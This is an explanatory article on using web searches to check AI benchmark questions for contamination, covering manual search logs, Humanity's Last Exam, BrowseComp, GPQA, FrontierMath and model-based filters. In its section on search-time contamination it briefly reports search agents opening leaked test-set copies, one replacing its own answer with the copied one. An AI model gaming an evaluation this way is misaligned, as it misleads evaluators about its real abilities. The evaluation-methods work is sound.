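# Web search as a contamination check for AI benchmark questions

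## Benchmark questions, contamination and what "searchable" means

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give an AI model to measure what it can do. People who build benchmarks often require that the answers cannot be found with a simple web search, meaning a few ordinary queries and a look at the top results. They do this because language models learn from text, much of it from the web. If a question and its answer are already online, a model may have been trained on both, and a correct reply is then weak evidence of ability.

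A benchmark is made up of items, each consisting of a question and a reference answer that graders count as correct. MMLU, long a standard test for language models, has thousands of multiple-choice items in dozens of academic and professional subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) is a harder test, with 2,500 items gathered from nearly 1,000 experts. About a quarter of them are multiple-choice, and the rest have a short exact answer. A program or a second language model compares each reply with the reference answer, and the score is the share of items on which the two agree.

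Most readers of a benchmark score want to know how the model would do on similar questions, not just the ones in the set. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The plain percentage can estimate either one, but generalized accuracy needs a wider margin of error because the benchmark's builders could have drawn different questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when the data don't show which would do better on similar questions.

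A benchmark score predicts how a model will do on similar questions only if the model has not already seen the benchmark's questions. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) explains that machine-learning developers keep test sets separate from training data for this reason. Suppose a model can answer 40% of fresh questions of the kind in a 500-question benchmark, but it saw 50 of the 500 in training and now gets 95% of those 50 right. Its expected score is 45.5%. The usual margin of error for 500 questions is about 4.4 points either way, so the reported range is roughly 41% to 50%, which excludes the true figure of 40%. A longer benchmark with the same share of leaked questions would only narrow the range around the wrong number. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation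 and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, adds that a system trained on a benchmark's style of question may also score higher than it would on unseen data.

### From web page to training data

Benchmark questions can enter training data through published web pages. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a text collection used to train several early large models, and identified two ways a test set can get into such a collection. The builders may have assembled the test from web text, as happened with a well-known set of IMDB film reviews, or someone may upload the finished test afterwards, for instance to the code-sharing site GitHub. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) add looser channels: blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that keep the structure of a problem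 but change its surface details.

Next, a crawler copies the page. Most developers do not crawl the whole web themselves but use Common Crawl, a free public archive that releases new snapshots about once a month. They then filter the pages. The C4 dataset, for example, started from the April 2019 snapshot. Its filters removed, among other things, lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. They kept 365 million of 1.1 billion English documents. Such filters can separate a question from its answer. C4's would delete the line "Answer: B", which has two words and no closing punctuation, but could well keep the question above it.

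Newer pipelines follow the same steps on a larger scale. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose web data started as 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Deduplication normally keeps one copy of an item, so it does not remove the item from the data. In the final mix, web pages supplied 76% of the text and academic PDFs another 14%, so a question that appears only in a journal article can also get in.

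Many developers also try to delete known benchmark items from their training data, a step they call decontamination. The usual method looks for runs of consecutive words that the training text shares with a test item, which can remove harmless text and miss reworded test items. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), whose web data extend to October 2025, reports that the step removed too much, so a list of permitted phrases was added. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that word matching misses near-duplicates, which pose the same problem in other words, numbers, notation or language. The Olmo 3 training data contained a near-duplicate of every item in the test set of MBPP, a programming benchmark.

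Some training text was never a web page. The JoyAI team used language models to rewrite Common Crawl passages as question-answer pairs and to derive graduate-level questions from scientific papers. A pipeline like that could produce a close match to a benchmark item even if no search engine had indexed such a match.

Outsiders can seldom trace whether a benchmark question ended up in a model's training data, because most developers do not disclose what they trained on. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) looked at 30 models and found enough published data on train-test overlap for 9 of them. People who want to know whether a model was trained on a question therefore usually search the public web as a stand-in for the training data.

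### Kinds of contamination

Training contamination occurs when a benchmark item, or a near-duplicate of it, is in the data a model learned from. Dodge and colleagues distinguish input-only contamination, where the question appears without its answer (as it would if C4's filter had removed the answer line), from input-and-label contamination, where the question and answer appear together. In *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) consider input-and-label contamination generally more harmful because a model can memorise the link from question to answer, but they add that seeing the question alone may still give some advantage.

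Search-time contamination happens when a model with web access retrieves a benchmark's own questions or answers during the test. Han and colleagues found search agents opening copies of test sets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, and in one case an agent replaced its own result with the one in the copy. This kind of contamination does not depend on the training data, and CAISI, the AI evaluation centre within NIST, points out that it can happen even with questions newer than the model. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees: a search result that reveals only the benchmark's name, a page that has the question or its source passage but no answer, and a page that has both question and answer.

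### Three things "searchable" can mean

Suppose a physics benchmark contains this question: "How high would a ball rise on Titan, Saturn's largest moon, if someone threw it straight up at 10 metres per second and nothing slowed it but gravity?" The reference answer is 37 metres. To work it out, a solver needs the formula *h* = *v*²/2*g* and the strength of gravity on Titan, *g*, which is about 1.35 metres per second squared. The speed of the throw, *v*, is given in the question, so the height is 100/2.7, or about 37 metres.

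One possible meaning of "searchable" is that the question appears online word for word, for example on a teacher's worksheet. Someone who pastes the question into a search engine can then find the worksheet, but they will find the answer there only if it includes a key.

A page may also state the answer even though nobody has ever posed the question. For example, an astronomy blog mentions that a ball thrown at 10 metres per second would climb 37 metres on Titan. An exact search for the benchmark question's wording finds nothing, but a search for "throwing a ball on Titan" finds the blog.

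A question is searchable in the weakest sense when books and papers contain the knowledge needed to work out the answer, but no worksheet or blog gives the answer itself. For example, a reference table lists Titan's gravity and a mechanics textbook gives the formula, but the solver has to recognize that the value belongs in that formula.

Real test sets show the same separation between source material and questions. In QNLI, a language test, a model must decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question. Dodge and colleagues found 53.6% of the test sentences verbatim in C4, but only 1.8% of the questions.

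A rule against searchable items cannot sensibly use the weakest sense of "searchable", because almost every question with a settled answer rests on published knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, accepts non-trivial syntheses of published information. In the useful sense, an item is searchable if a person or model can find its answer with a simple search. The blog and the worksheet with a key make the Titan item searchable in this sense, but the textbook and the table do not.

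Definitions of contamination differ on cases like the blog. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) counts any leaked information that signals the correct label for a test example, which, read literally, might include the blog's remark. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) distinguishes exposure to the source text from exposure to the labels, and calls an experiment completely invalid only when the model has been exposed to the test set's labels. The narrower approach seems better here. A test of factual knowledge presupposes that the model has read the facts somewhere, so no such test could be clean if reading them counted as contamination.

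How much each situation matters depends on what the score is for.

| What is online | Score as a measure of reasoning | Score as a measure of knowledge | Score as a measure of web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item with its answer | Serious threat: recall replaces the working | Serious threat: the model may know this line and little else on the subject | Serious threat: the model copies the key |
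| A page that states the answer | Serious threat: no working needed | Little threat if the model works without the web; with the web, lookup replaces knowledge | Threat only if the page is too easy to find |
| Only the underlying knowledge | No threat: the model still has to combine the parts | No threat: this is what the test is about | Some threat: a well-read model may not need to search |

The table does not cover the worksheet without an answer key. That worksheet is less of a threat to all three uses, though a model that has seen the question may also have seen a discussion of it elsewhere.

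A test of web research needs its answers to be online, but a model that already knows them can answer without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed all search tools from models taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-research questions. The best model still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. This closed-book success, meaning success without the web or other sources, does not show whether the model had seen the questions before or had simply read widely, and the researchers stress that broad knowledge alone can be enough. The distinction hardly matters for measuring search skill, because the score is too high either way. The researchers therefore wrote new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. That remedy would not help a benchmark of physics reasoning, because a model ought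 to know centuries-old formulas such as the one for the height of a throw.

### The two reasons for checking

Phan and colleagues ask for "non-searchable" questions so that models cannot "rely on memorization or simple retrieval methods". Memorization and retrieval are two separate reasons to check questions with a web search.

Memorisation happens during training. If a page with the item and its answer is online today, a crawler may have copied it before the model's training data cutoff, the filters may have let it through, and the model may have retained it. Any of these steps might not have happened, and Reddy and Karmakar say that web presence is not proof of memorisation. Still, an item that fails the check carries a risk that the benchmark's builder can avoid by writing a different question.

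Retrieval is a problem even if every model's training data are uncontaminated. A benchmark that claims to test expert knowledge of planetary science should not contain a question that a novice with a phone can answer in a minute. Evaluators call this construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. If the blog's remark about Titan is the top search result, the question tests whether a person, or a model with web access, looked up the answer.

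The two reasons for searching don't always both apply to an item. If the blog post went up last week, no model from last year can have memorised the item, but a novice can already look it up. If the worksheet and its key were online for years and the school has since deleted them, a search today finds nothing, but the item may still be in training data from an older crawl. The two reasons also call for different queries. To check for memorisation, a checker should search for the item's own wording and close variants. To check for lookup, they should type what a novice would type.

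## Checking a question by hand

To check an item by hand, a person runs a handful of searches, logs what comes up and decides whether to keep the question. Six searches cover most of the ground:

1. Search for the exact wording. Put a distinctive run of eight to twelve words in quotation marks, then do the same with a second run from elsewhere in the question. One changed word defeats a quoted search, so two short runs work better than the whole text.
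2. Search for the distinctive terms without quotation marks: the names, numbers and technical words that few other pages would combine.
3. Search for the expected answer together with the main entity in the question. This finds pages that state the fact but never pose the question.
4. Search for a paraphrase, worded as someone outside the field would put it.
5. Search textbooks and papers, for instance through Google Books and Google Scholar, for the same exercise or a published result that gives the answer.
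6. Search in another language if the subject has a home there, as a French exam problem or a Japanese court case would. Try other units and notation too.

Even all six will miss many near-duplicates, but they catch a good deal that one pasted query would not.

A checker who wants to imitate a novice can stop after the first page of results, since more than 97% of clicks happen there, according to an estimate cited in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026). A checker looking for copies of the question should read further, because a crawler can collect a page that ranks fortieth as easily as one that ranks first.

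Search results also vary from one run to the next. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 Google queries twice at the same moment, from the same place and the same kind of device. Of all the sources in the two lists of ordinary results, 78% on average appeared in both. Switching between phone and desktop reduced that to 69%. Google's and Bing's ranked lists had little in common, scoring 0.14 on a scale where 1 means identical. Trying a second search engine is therefore more useful than repeating the search on the first.

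Because search results are unstable, a note such as "searched, nothing found" is of little use a year later. The log should give each query exactly as the checker typed it, with the engine, date, country and device. It should also list the top five or so results with their addresses, and include a saved copy of any page that mattered.

A match only shows that a question needs a closer look. *EULER* (2026), a paper on AI systems for mathematical discovery, describes an audit in which any shared wording, title or named object raised an alert. Two curators who had not seen how the systems performed then judged whether the matching text would materially shorten the route to a solution. They decided that it would for 23 of the 146 alerts. The team replaced 18 tasks and, in the other five cases, kept the task but blocked the affected route. More than four in five alerts were harmless, so discarding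 every question with a match would remove many good ones.

A reviewer can reject a question if it already appears online with its answer, because a light rewrite would only produce a near-duplicate of a page that models may have read. The reviewer can rewrite the question if a page states the answer but the idea behind the question could take another form, or if the question is online without an answer. If the searches turn up only the knowledge a solver would need, the reviewer can keep the question.

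### The Titan question, step by step

The invented Titan question from the previous section, with its reference answer of 37 metres, can go through the whole procedure. The log might look like this:

| Search | Query | What came up |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "if someone threw it straight up at 10 metres per second" | Nothing |
| Distinctive terms | Titan gravity ball thrown upward 10 m/s height | Tables of Titan's gravity; a worksheet with a similar question about the Moon |
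| Answer and entity | "37 metres" Titan ball | An astronomy blog: a ball thrown at 10 metres per second would climb 37 metres |
| Paraphrase | how high could I throw a ball on Titan | The same blog, as the second result |
| Textbooks and papers | Titan surface gravity vertical throw | The formula and the value of *g*, but no worked answer |
| Other language and units | Wie hoch fliegt ein Ball auf dem Titan; "121 feet" Titan ball | Nothing |

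The blog first turned up in a search that used the answer, which a novice would not know. That result shows only that the answer is online, where a crawler may have found it. A novice could easily type the paraphrase, though, and would see the blog near the top of the results. The item therefore fails both checks, because its answer is online and a novice could find it.

The quickest repair is to change the speed to 12 metres per second, which makes the answer 53 metres. No page gives that figure, so the answer search now finds nothing. But searching for the paraphrase still finds the blog. Because height grows with the square of the speed, a reader, or a model that had memorised the blog's sentence, could multiply 37 by 1.44 to get the new answer.

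A better rewrite changes what the solver has to work out: "A launcher on Titan fires a ball straight up, and the ball lands 20 seconds later. How high would the ball rise on Mars if launched at the same speed? Ignore air resistance." The ball spends 10 seconds rising on Titan, so it leaves at 10 × 1.35, or 13.5 metres per second. Gravity on Mars is about 3.71 metres per second squared, which gives a height of 13.5²/7.42, or about 25 metres.

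The checker now repeats all six searches with the new wording and the new answer, because the rewritten question could match a different page. Suppose the searches return the two gravity values, the formula and the old blog post, whose figure of 37 metres no longer helps. The item then passes, at least on the ordinary search results.

### What Humanity's Last Exam asked of its reviewers

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) left this kind of check largely to its expert reviewers. The submission site tested each question on several language models, and questions the models failed went to two rounds of human review. In the first round, reviewers scored each question from 0 to 5. The instructions, which Phan and colleagues published, ask for questions that are "original and not derived from textbooks or Google". A question that is searchable on the web scores 0, which means discard.

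The second round used a scale from 0 to 6, on which 5 meant good enough to include. A question that was easy to find online was supposed to score 3, like other easy questions. This time the organisers defined "found online" as found through a simple search, and they allowed material from research papers, journals and books.

The two rules conflict, if read literally, on any question that comes from a book. They are consistent if the first rule concerns where the question came from and the second concerns where its answer can be found. Under that reading, a contributor may not copy an exercise but may ask about something a specialist would know from the literature. First-round reviewers in fields such as psychology and philosophy are instructed to look for a reference to a book, a paper or a standard theory in the contributor's explanation, which supports this reading.

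Contributors seem to have understood the rule that way too. Cesare Giulio Ardito, a mathematician with two questions in the set, described in a blog post how he went through his old notebooks and textbooks for ideas. Models solved most of what he wrote on master's-level topics, and he had more success with obscure theorems from his doctoral field. Looking through textbooks for ideas is derivation from them in a loose sense, but presumably not the kind the rule was meant to stop.

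Some questions could still get different results under the two rules. One of HLE's published sample questions asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. If an anatomy paper gives the number in one sentence, a first-round reviewer who found the paper through Google could score the question 0. A second-round reviewer could accept it because the source is a research paper.

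Allowing questions whose answers appear in published papers is easier to justify when the concern is lookup than when it is memorisation. A novice is unlikely to find one sentence deep in a journal article, but a model's training data may well include the whole article. Banning published sources, however, would make answers harder to verify. HLE deliberately includes some questions that draw on contributors' own experiments, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that outside reviewers often struggle to verify these from the literature. A question with no trace online passes every search, but the reviewer has to take more of the answer on trust.

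The organisers estimated that a review would take 3 to 5 minutes, and each question received one to three reviews in the first round. The reviewer also had to judge the question's level and precision, see whether the answer looked plausible, confirm that the models had failed and write feedback. That leaves perhaps a minute or two for searching, which is enough to paste the question into Google and skim the first page. Doing so would catch a copied exercise or a fact from the opening of a Wikipedia article, but there isn't time for six searches, and there is hardly time to open a paper and find the relevant paragraph.

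The more careful reviewers in HLE's later audits also missed things. Sometimes one expert knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that was essential for confirming the answer and that the others had overlooked. After release, the organisers also removed questions that were easy to find with a search.

The number of submissions helps explain the short reviews. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper published in *Nature*, reports that about 13,000 reached human review. Searching for ten minutes on each would have taken more than 2,100 hours. Doing the same for only the 2,500 questions in the public set would have taken about 420 hours, which is realistic for a project with a $500,000 prize pool. It would have been sensible to run a quick search on every submission and a full one on the finalists.

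### BrowseComp and other tests of web research

BrowseComp questions need a different check because their answers are supposed to be on the web. *LakeQA* (2026), a paper on another question-answering benchmark, describes how BrowseComp's question writers worked. They started from a known fact and added conditions until only that fact met them all. They then confirmed that up to five simple search-engine queries did not directly reveal the answer and that leading models of the time failed to find it. If another person could find the answer within 10 minutes, the writer added more conditions.

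*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to the Chinese web and described the searches in more detail. Writers tried three combinations of keywords on each of Baidu, Bing and Google, and revised the question if the answer appeared on the first page of results from any engine. One question asks for a television drama whose second female lead entered show business in 1993, whose first female lead's current husband comes from Huzhou, and whose male lead appeared on a famous New Year gala six years later. The clues are all matters of record, but a solver has to work out which actors they describe.

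The project also shows how much a writer's own searches can miss. After 480 questions had passed nine keyword searches by their writers and a trial on two web-connected models, colleagues tried to solve one another's questions using only search engines, with at most 10 minutes for each. They solved 76, about one in six. Ten minutes allows more than a simple search, so not all 76 would have broken HLE's rule. Zhou and colleagues had expected some easy questions to pass the earlier checks, because writers differ in search skill and prior knowledge. A builder who can add only one more safeguard should probably have a second person search.

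*LiveBrowseComp* has a stricter standard. The answer must not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question or a trivial rewording of it. The builders also drop a question if any of three people solves it within 30 minutes. Writers record every page they visit while making a question, so a reviewer can retrace how they found the answer.

For benchmarks like these, a search for the answer together with the main entity should find a supporting page. BrowseComp-ZH requires at least one authoritative page for each answer, and without one, nobody could confirm the answer. But that page should be hard to find from the question alone. If the astronomy blog had come up only when the checker typed "37 metres", and never for a paraphrase, a test of web research could keep the original Titan question, at least as far as this check goes. A test of physics reasoning should still rewrite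 it, because a model may have read the blog in training.

### FrontierMath and the claim of originality

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, has the opposite requirement, that the problem should not be anywhere online. In the announcement, *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) require problems to be "novel and unpublished". They say expert reviewers checked the problems for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and also checked that a guess made without doing the mathematics had less than a 1% chance of being right.

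The announcement does not describe the search for earlier versions of a problem, but the benchmark's technical report, by Glazer and colleagues (2024), does. A core team of mathematicians checked problems by hand against mathematics websites, online repositories and academic publications, and ran them through two plagiarism detectors, Quetext and Copyscape. The hand check is valuable because a specialist may recognise a result that no search query would find. But expert review can miss a lot. Second reviews of a random sample in 2024 found errors in about 1 problem in 20, whereas the June 2026 update in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* addressed errors in 42% of problems. A wrong solution is a different fault from an unoriginal problem, but if reviewers overlooked that many errors in the text they were checking, they could also overlook a similar problem in a paper they had never read.

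*EternalMath* (2026), a benchmark that turns recent mathematical results into problems, automatically discards a candidate if its text exactly matches a problem in major mathematical collections, or if its similarity score with any public benchmark problem exceeds 0.85. Other researchers can repeat this test, which they cannot do with a reviewer's impression. But the test only compares new problems with existing ones, so it would miss an answer in a journal article.

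FrontierMath relies heavily on secrecy. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, mentions strict data-protection protocols during writing, and Epoch AI has made only 12 of the 338 problems public. Secrecy keeps new problems off the web, but a checker still has to search for earlier versions in case a problem was not original. Pasting a secret problem into a search engine discloses it to the company that runs the engine, so a checker can search for the general theorem behind the problem instead. The answer alone is also a good query when it is a very large number, since a 15-digit integer seldom appears on an unrelated page.

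### When the results page answers the question

HLE was collecting questions in the autumn of 2024, when a simple search still mostly meant reading a list of links. Google now often places an AI Overview, a summary written by one of its Gemini models, above those links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that the feature was available in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 by 2025.

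Benchmark questions are the kind of query that tends to produce an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues found Overviews on 64.7% of trending searches phrased as questions in March and April 2026, compared with 9.5% of other trending searches. In September 2026, for *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, to Google word for word and got an Overview for 96.4% of them. A checker who pastes in a whole question should therefore expect an AI-written answer, at least on medical topics.

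An answer shown at the top of the results page should count as part of a simple search. A novice only has to type the question and read it, which takes less skill than choosing among ten links.

This makes the 2024 standard considerably stricter, even if no new page has gone online since. Overviews draw on pages that a first-page check would miss. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Overviews were absent from the first page of ordinary results. An Overview can also combine sources. HLE accepted questions that required a non-trivial synthesis of published information, which a human searcher had to do. The rewritten Titan question passed because the results page offered only two gravity values and a formula. A language model can easily put these together, and if the Overview gives the answer "about 25 metres", the question fails.

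However, a correct Overview does not show that the answer was already online. In the HealthBench study, 327 Overviews cited no source. The checker should open any pages the Overview cites. If one of them states the answer, ordinary search can find it, and the item may also be in training data. If none does, the model may have worked the answer out. The item is then too easy for a benchmark of hard questions, but the checker has no evidence of a leak. Either way, the checker has to remove or change the item and should log the reason.

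A wrong Overview is weak evidence that an item is safe. When Agnoli and colleagues graded the HealthBench Overviews against physicians' criteria, the Overviews earned only 38.2% of the available points, so failure is common even on questions with well-documented answers. Overviews are also less stable than ordinary results. When Grossman and colleagues repeated a query under the same conditions, 66% of the sources appeared in both Overviews, compared with 78% for the ordinary list. Even changing "what is" to "what's" altered the sources further. A checker should run the question and a paraphrase at least twice each, save the text, and treat a single correct answer as a hit.

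BrowseComp-ZH used a similar standard before Overviews became so common. It tested its questions on GPT-4o and DeepSeek with web search on, and revised any that both models consistently answered with little effort. Builders who want results comparable with a check from 2024 can still hide the Overview by adding "-AI" to the query or choosing Google's Web tab. They should say in the benchmark's documentation whether they hid it, because the same question can pass with the Overview hidden and fail with it showing.

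## Comparing answers with and without the web

The checker can also give the question to a person or model with web access and see whether the answer is correct. This tests things that a log of search results doesn't show, such as whether the solver recognises a useful page and can combine several pages into an answer.

To measure how much the web helps, a benchmark builder also needs to know how well equally able solvers do without it. Tests on people usually leave out the condition without the web, because people's time is expensive and nobody can come to the same question fresh twice. A model can answer a question once with search and once without, with no memory of the earlier attempt.

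### People with a browser

The best-known test of this kind on people comes from GPQA, a 2023 set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry whose title calls them "Google-proof". The builders gave each question to experts in its field and to three skilled non-experts with advanced training in another field. The non-experts had full access to the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. They got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. The experts got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports these results, and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) summarises them in an appendix.

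The non-experts found very little. If they found or worked out the answer to a share *p* of the questions and guessed blindly on the rest, then *p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) = 0.34, so *p* is 12%. The true share may be even lower. If they could always rule out one wrong option, guessing alone would have given them 33%, and half an hour of searching would have added almost nothing.

The experts' score matters as much as the non-experts' because people also fail questions that are badly worded or have a wrong reference answer, and such questions would look Google-proof. Experts did much better than non-experts, so most of the questions must have answers that someone with the right training can reach.

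GPQA's most widely used part, the Diamond subset, applies this logic to individual questions. It contains 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and at least two of the three non-experts did not. If each non-expert has a 90% chance of finding the answer to a question, the chance that at least two fail is about 3%. If each has a 50% chance, it rises to 50%. The Diamond subset should therefore contain very few questions that a simple search would answer, but probably some that a persistent searcher could answer.

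The selection also lowers the scores of the non-experts whose answers were used to choose the items. Non-experts with a true success rate of 34% on every item would score only about 20% on the items kept, because the rule keeps those on which they happened to do badly. A fair human baseline for a subset like Diamond requires people whose answers were not used in the selection.

A quick search shows whether a page with the answer comes up near the top. GPQA's test shows that capable people with plenty of time mostly could not find the answer, even by combining sources. The test is much weaker evidence about whether a model has memorised the answer. A physicist who does not know the name of a biochemical pathway may never type the query that leads to the right paper, but a crawler can still collect that paper for training data.

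SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a similar screen for the Virology Capabilities Test, which removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. After this screen, peer review and editing, 322 of more than 500 submissions remained. Expert virologists then averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, while o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test. These experts did far worse than GPQA's, so there is less assurance that a specialist can reach each reference answer. SecureBio attributes the experts' low scores to individual experts being worse than expected at identifying their field's consensus.

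How long people search also matters. *LiveBrowseComp* had people attempt BrowseComp questions and told them to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the questions. BrowseComp's own check stopped at 10 minutes, which suits a rule against questions that simple searches can answer but shows little about what people can find with more time.

### The filter in Humanity's Last Exam

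Phan and colleagues used models rather than people to flag searchable questions in HLE, which had 2,700 public questions in early 2025. Having three people each spend half an hour on every question would have taken more than 4,000 hours of work. They called a question potentially searchable if a model with search tools answered it correctly but a model without search got it wrong. The models were GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o with search, both from OpenAI, and the Sonar models from the search company Perplexity. They then audited each potentially searchable question by hand and removed any that were easy to find on the web.

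The rule sorts every question into one of four groups:

| Without search | With search | Likely reasons | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The web supplied the answer or a missing fact, or the model got lucky | Flags the item for audit |
| Right | Right | The model knew the answer, worked it out or guessed; it may also be online | Nothing |
| Right | Wrong | A page misled the model, or its earlier answer was lucky | Nothing |
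| Wrong | Wrong | The model could not find the answer or did not recognise it | Nothing |

Scale AI, which built HLE with the Center for AI Safety, announced the final set of 2,500 questions in a leaderboard update dated 3 April 2025. Readers cannot work out the number of searchable questions from the cut from 2,700, because the organisers also removed questions in which outside readers had reported errors, and they replaced some of the removed questions from a backup pool.

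Scale AI added that current models' scores were similar before and after. That is reassuring for anyone comparing old scores with new ones, but it is almost no evidence of how many questions were searchable. HLE's official leaderboard mostly tests models without tools, and the rule only flags questions that a model without search got wrong, so removing them can hardly change the leaderboard scores. GPT-4o, for instance, scores 2.7%, which would be about 73 correct answers out of 2,700. If the organisers had removed 200 questions and GPT-4o had failed every one, its score would have risen to 2.9%.

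The effect would show up in scores with search. Suppose a model with search answers 270 of the 2,700 questions correctly, or 10%. If an audit removes 100 questions whose answers the model had found, its score drops to 170 out of 2,600, or 6.5%. A benchmark builder who wants to show what such a filter achieved should report scores with search from before and after filtering.

### How often luck triggers a flag

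A model that knows nothing and guesses among five options is wrong 80% of the time and right 20%. The chance that it guesses wrong without search and then right with search is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, so the rule flags about 16% of questions even when the web contributes nothing.

Roughly 650 of HLE's 2,700 questions are multiple-choice, and a pure guesser would trigger about 100 false flags on them. Suppose 30 of the 650 are easy to find online, and the search model gets such questions right 90% of the time. The rule flags 72% of them (0.8 × 0.9), or about 22. Fewer than one in five of the roughly 120 flagged questions would then be easy to find. Deleting every flagged question would mostly remove good ones, which is why the flagged questions are audited by hand.

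More options reduce the problem, and HLE's multiple-choice questions have at least five. With ten options, the rule flags 9% of questions by luck. On questions that need an exact answer, such as a name or a large number, a blind guess almost never succeeds. But luck can still affect the result if a model reasons its way to the right answer on only some runs. If the chance of success is *p* both with and without search, the rule flags the question with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 25% when *p* = 0.5.

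The models in HLE's filter probably got fewer questions right by luck than a pure guesser would. GPT-4o averaged 2.7%, while guessing among five options on just the multiple-choice questions would score nearly 5% overall. If search had made no difference to GPT-4o, at most 2.6% of all the questions, or about 70, would have been flagged by chance. Each additional model adds more chance flags.

A builder can estimate the effect of luck from the same runs by counting the questions that a model got right without search and wrong with it. A model that guesses does this 16% of the time, as often as the reverse. If 150 questions went from wrong to right and 90 went from right to wrong, then the web probably helped on about 60, and most of the other 90 were luck. The estimate is rough because search results sometimes mislead a model into changing a correct answer.

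Auditing the flagged questions can remove false flags, but it won't find searchable questions that the rule missed. In the example above, the rule missed about 8 of the 30 searchable questions, either because the model guessed right without search or because it answered wrong with search.

### Questions the model can already answer

A more serious gap is that the rule does not flag the invented Titan question from the earlier sections, although the hand check rejected it. A novice can find the answer on the astronomy blog with one query, but a good model knows Titan's gravity and the formula, so it answers "37 metres" with or without search.

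The comparison also shows no benefit from the web if the model has memorised the item, because the model gets the answer right both times. The rule is therefore least likely to flag the items that training contamination has affected most.

HLE's earlier filter, which tested questions on models at submission, covers part of this gap. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. Phan and colleagues required every model to get an exact-answer question wrong. For multiple-choice questions, they allowed one model to be right, since it could have guessed. None of these models had search, so the filter would normally have rejected a question that one of them had memorised well.

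The two filters work together quite well for the models of late 2024. The early one removes questions the models can already answer without the web, and the later one flags questions they can answer by searching. GPT-4o had failed nearly every question in the set, so nearly all of them could be flagged when it was the model being compared.

Some memorised questions could still pass. Multiple-choice questions are allowed one correct answer, so a question that only one model has memorised can pass. A question can also pass if models recall its answer inconsistently. If a single model recalls the answer half the time, the question has a 50% chance of passing on one attempt. If all six models recall it half the time, independently, the chance falls to under 2%. Testing several models therefore works well for catching widely known questions but less well for obscure ones.

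The scores show some of this unreliability. o1 still got 8.0% of HLE right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, although the filter was meant to remove questions that either model could answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* attributes this to noise in the models' answers and says the organisers chose to leave such questions in.

The larger limitation is that the filter covers only the models that the builders tried. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark about finding answers in a collection of documents, removed questions that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.1 could answer without consulting the documents. By the time the paper was written, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could answer some of the remaining questions from memory.

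On HLE the change has been much greater. *LiveBrowseComp* gave models four attempts at each HLE question without tools, and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 got 50.2% right at least once. Guessing inflates that number, since four independent random guesses among five options have a 59% chance of including the right answer. On the multiple-choice quarter of HLE, that could account for up to 14 points. Even so, Seed 2.0 answered at least a third of the benchmark by some means other than blind guessing. If someone repeated HLE's procedure with Seed 2.0, the rule would seldom flag those questions, even if a novice could find the answers online.

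### More runs and more models

Running each question several times both with and without search reduces the influence of luck. The table compares four versions of the rule on a question with five options. It assumes that without search the models can only guess, that with search they answer a question correctly 90% of the time if its answer can be found online, and that all runs are independent.

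| Rule | Unfindable question flagged by luck | Findable question flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one run each way | 16% | 72% |
| Three models, one run each way; any one can flag | 41% | 98% |
| Three models, one run each way; at least two must flag | 7% | 81% |
| One model, five runs each way; at least three more correct with search | 2% | 82% |

Running each question five times with the web and five times without, instead of once each, cuts the number of flags raised by chance to about an eighth and catches more of the questions whose answers can be found online. It also takes ten runs per question instead of two. Flagging a question when any of three models flags it catches nearly all of them, but gives the auditor a long list. If auditing a question takes a few minutes, the long list is probably worth it for a small benchmark, because the auditor can discard a false flag but will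 never look at a question that no model flagged. For thousands of questions, repeated runs make more sense.

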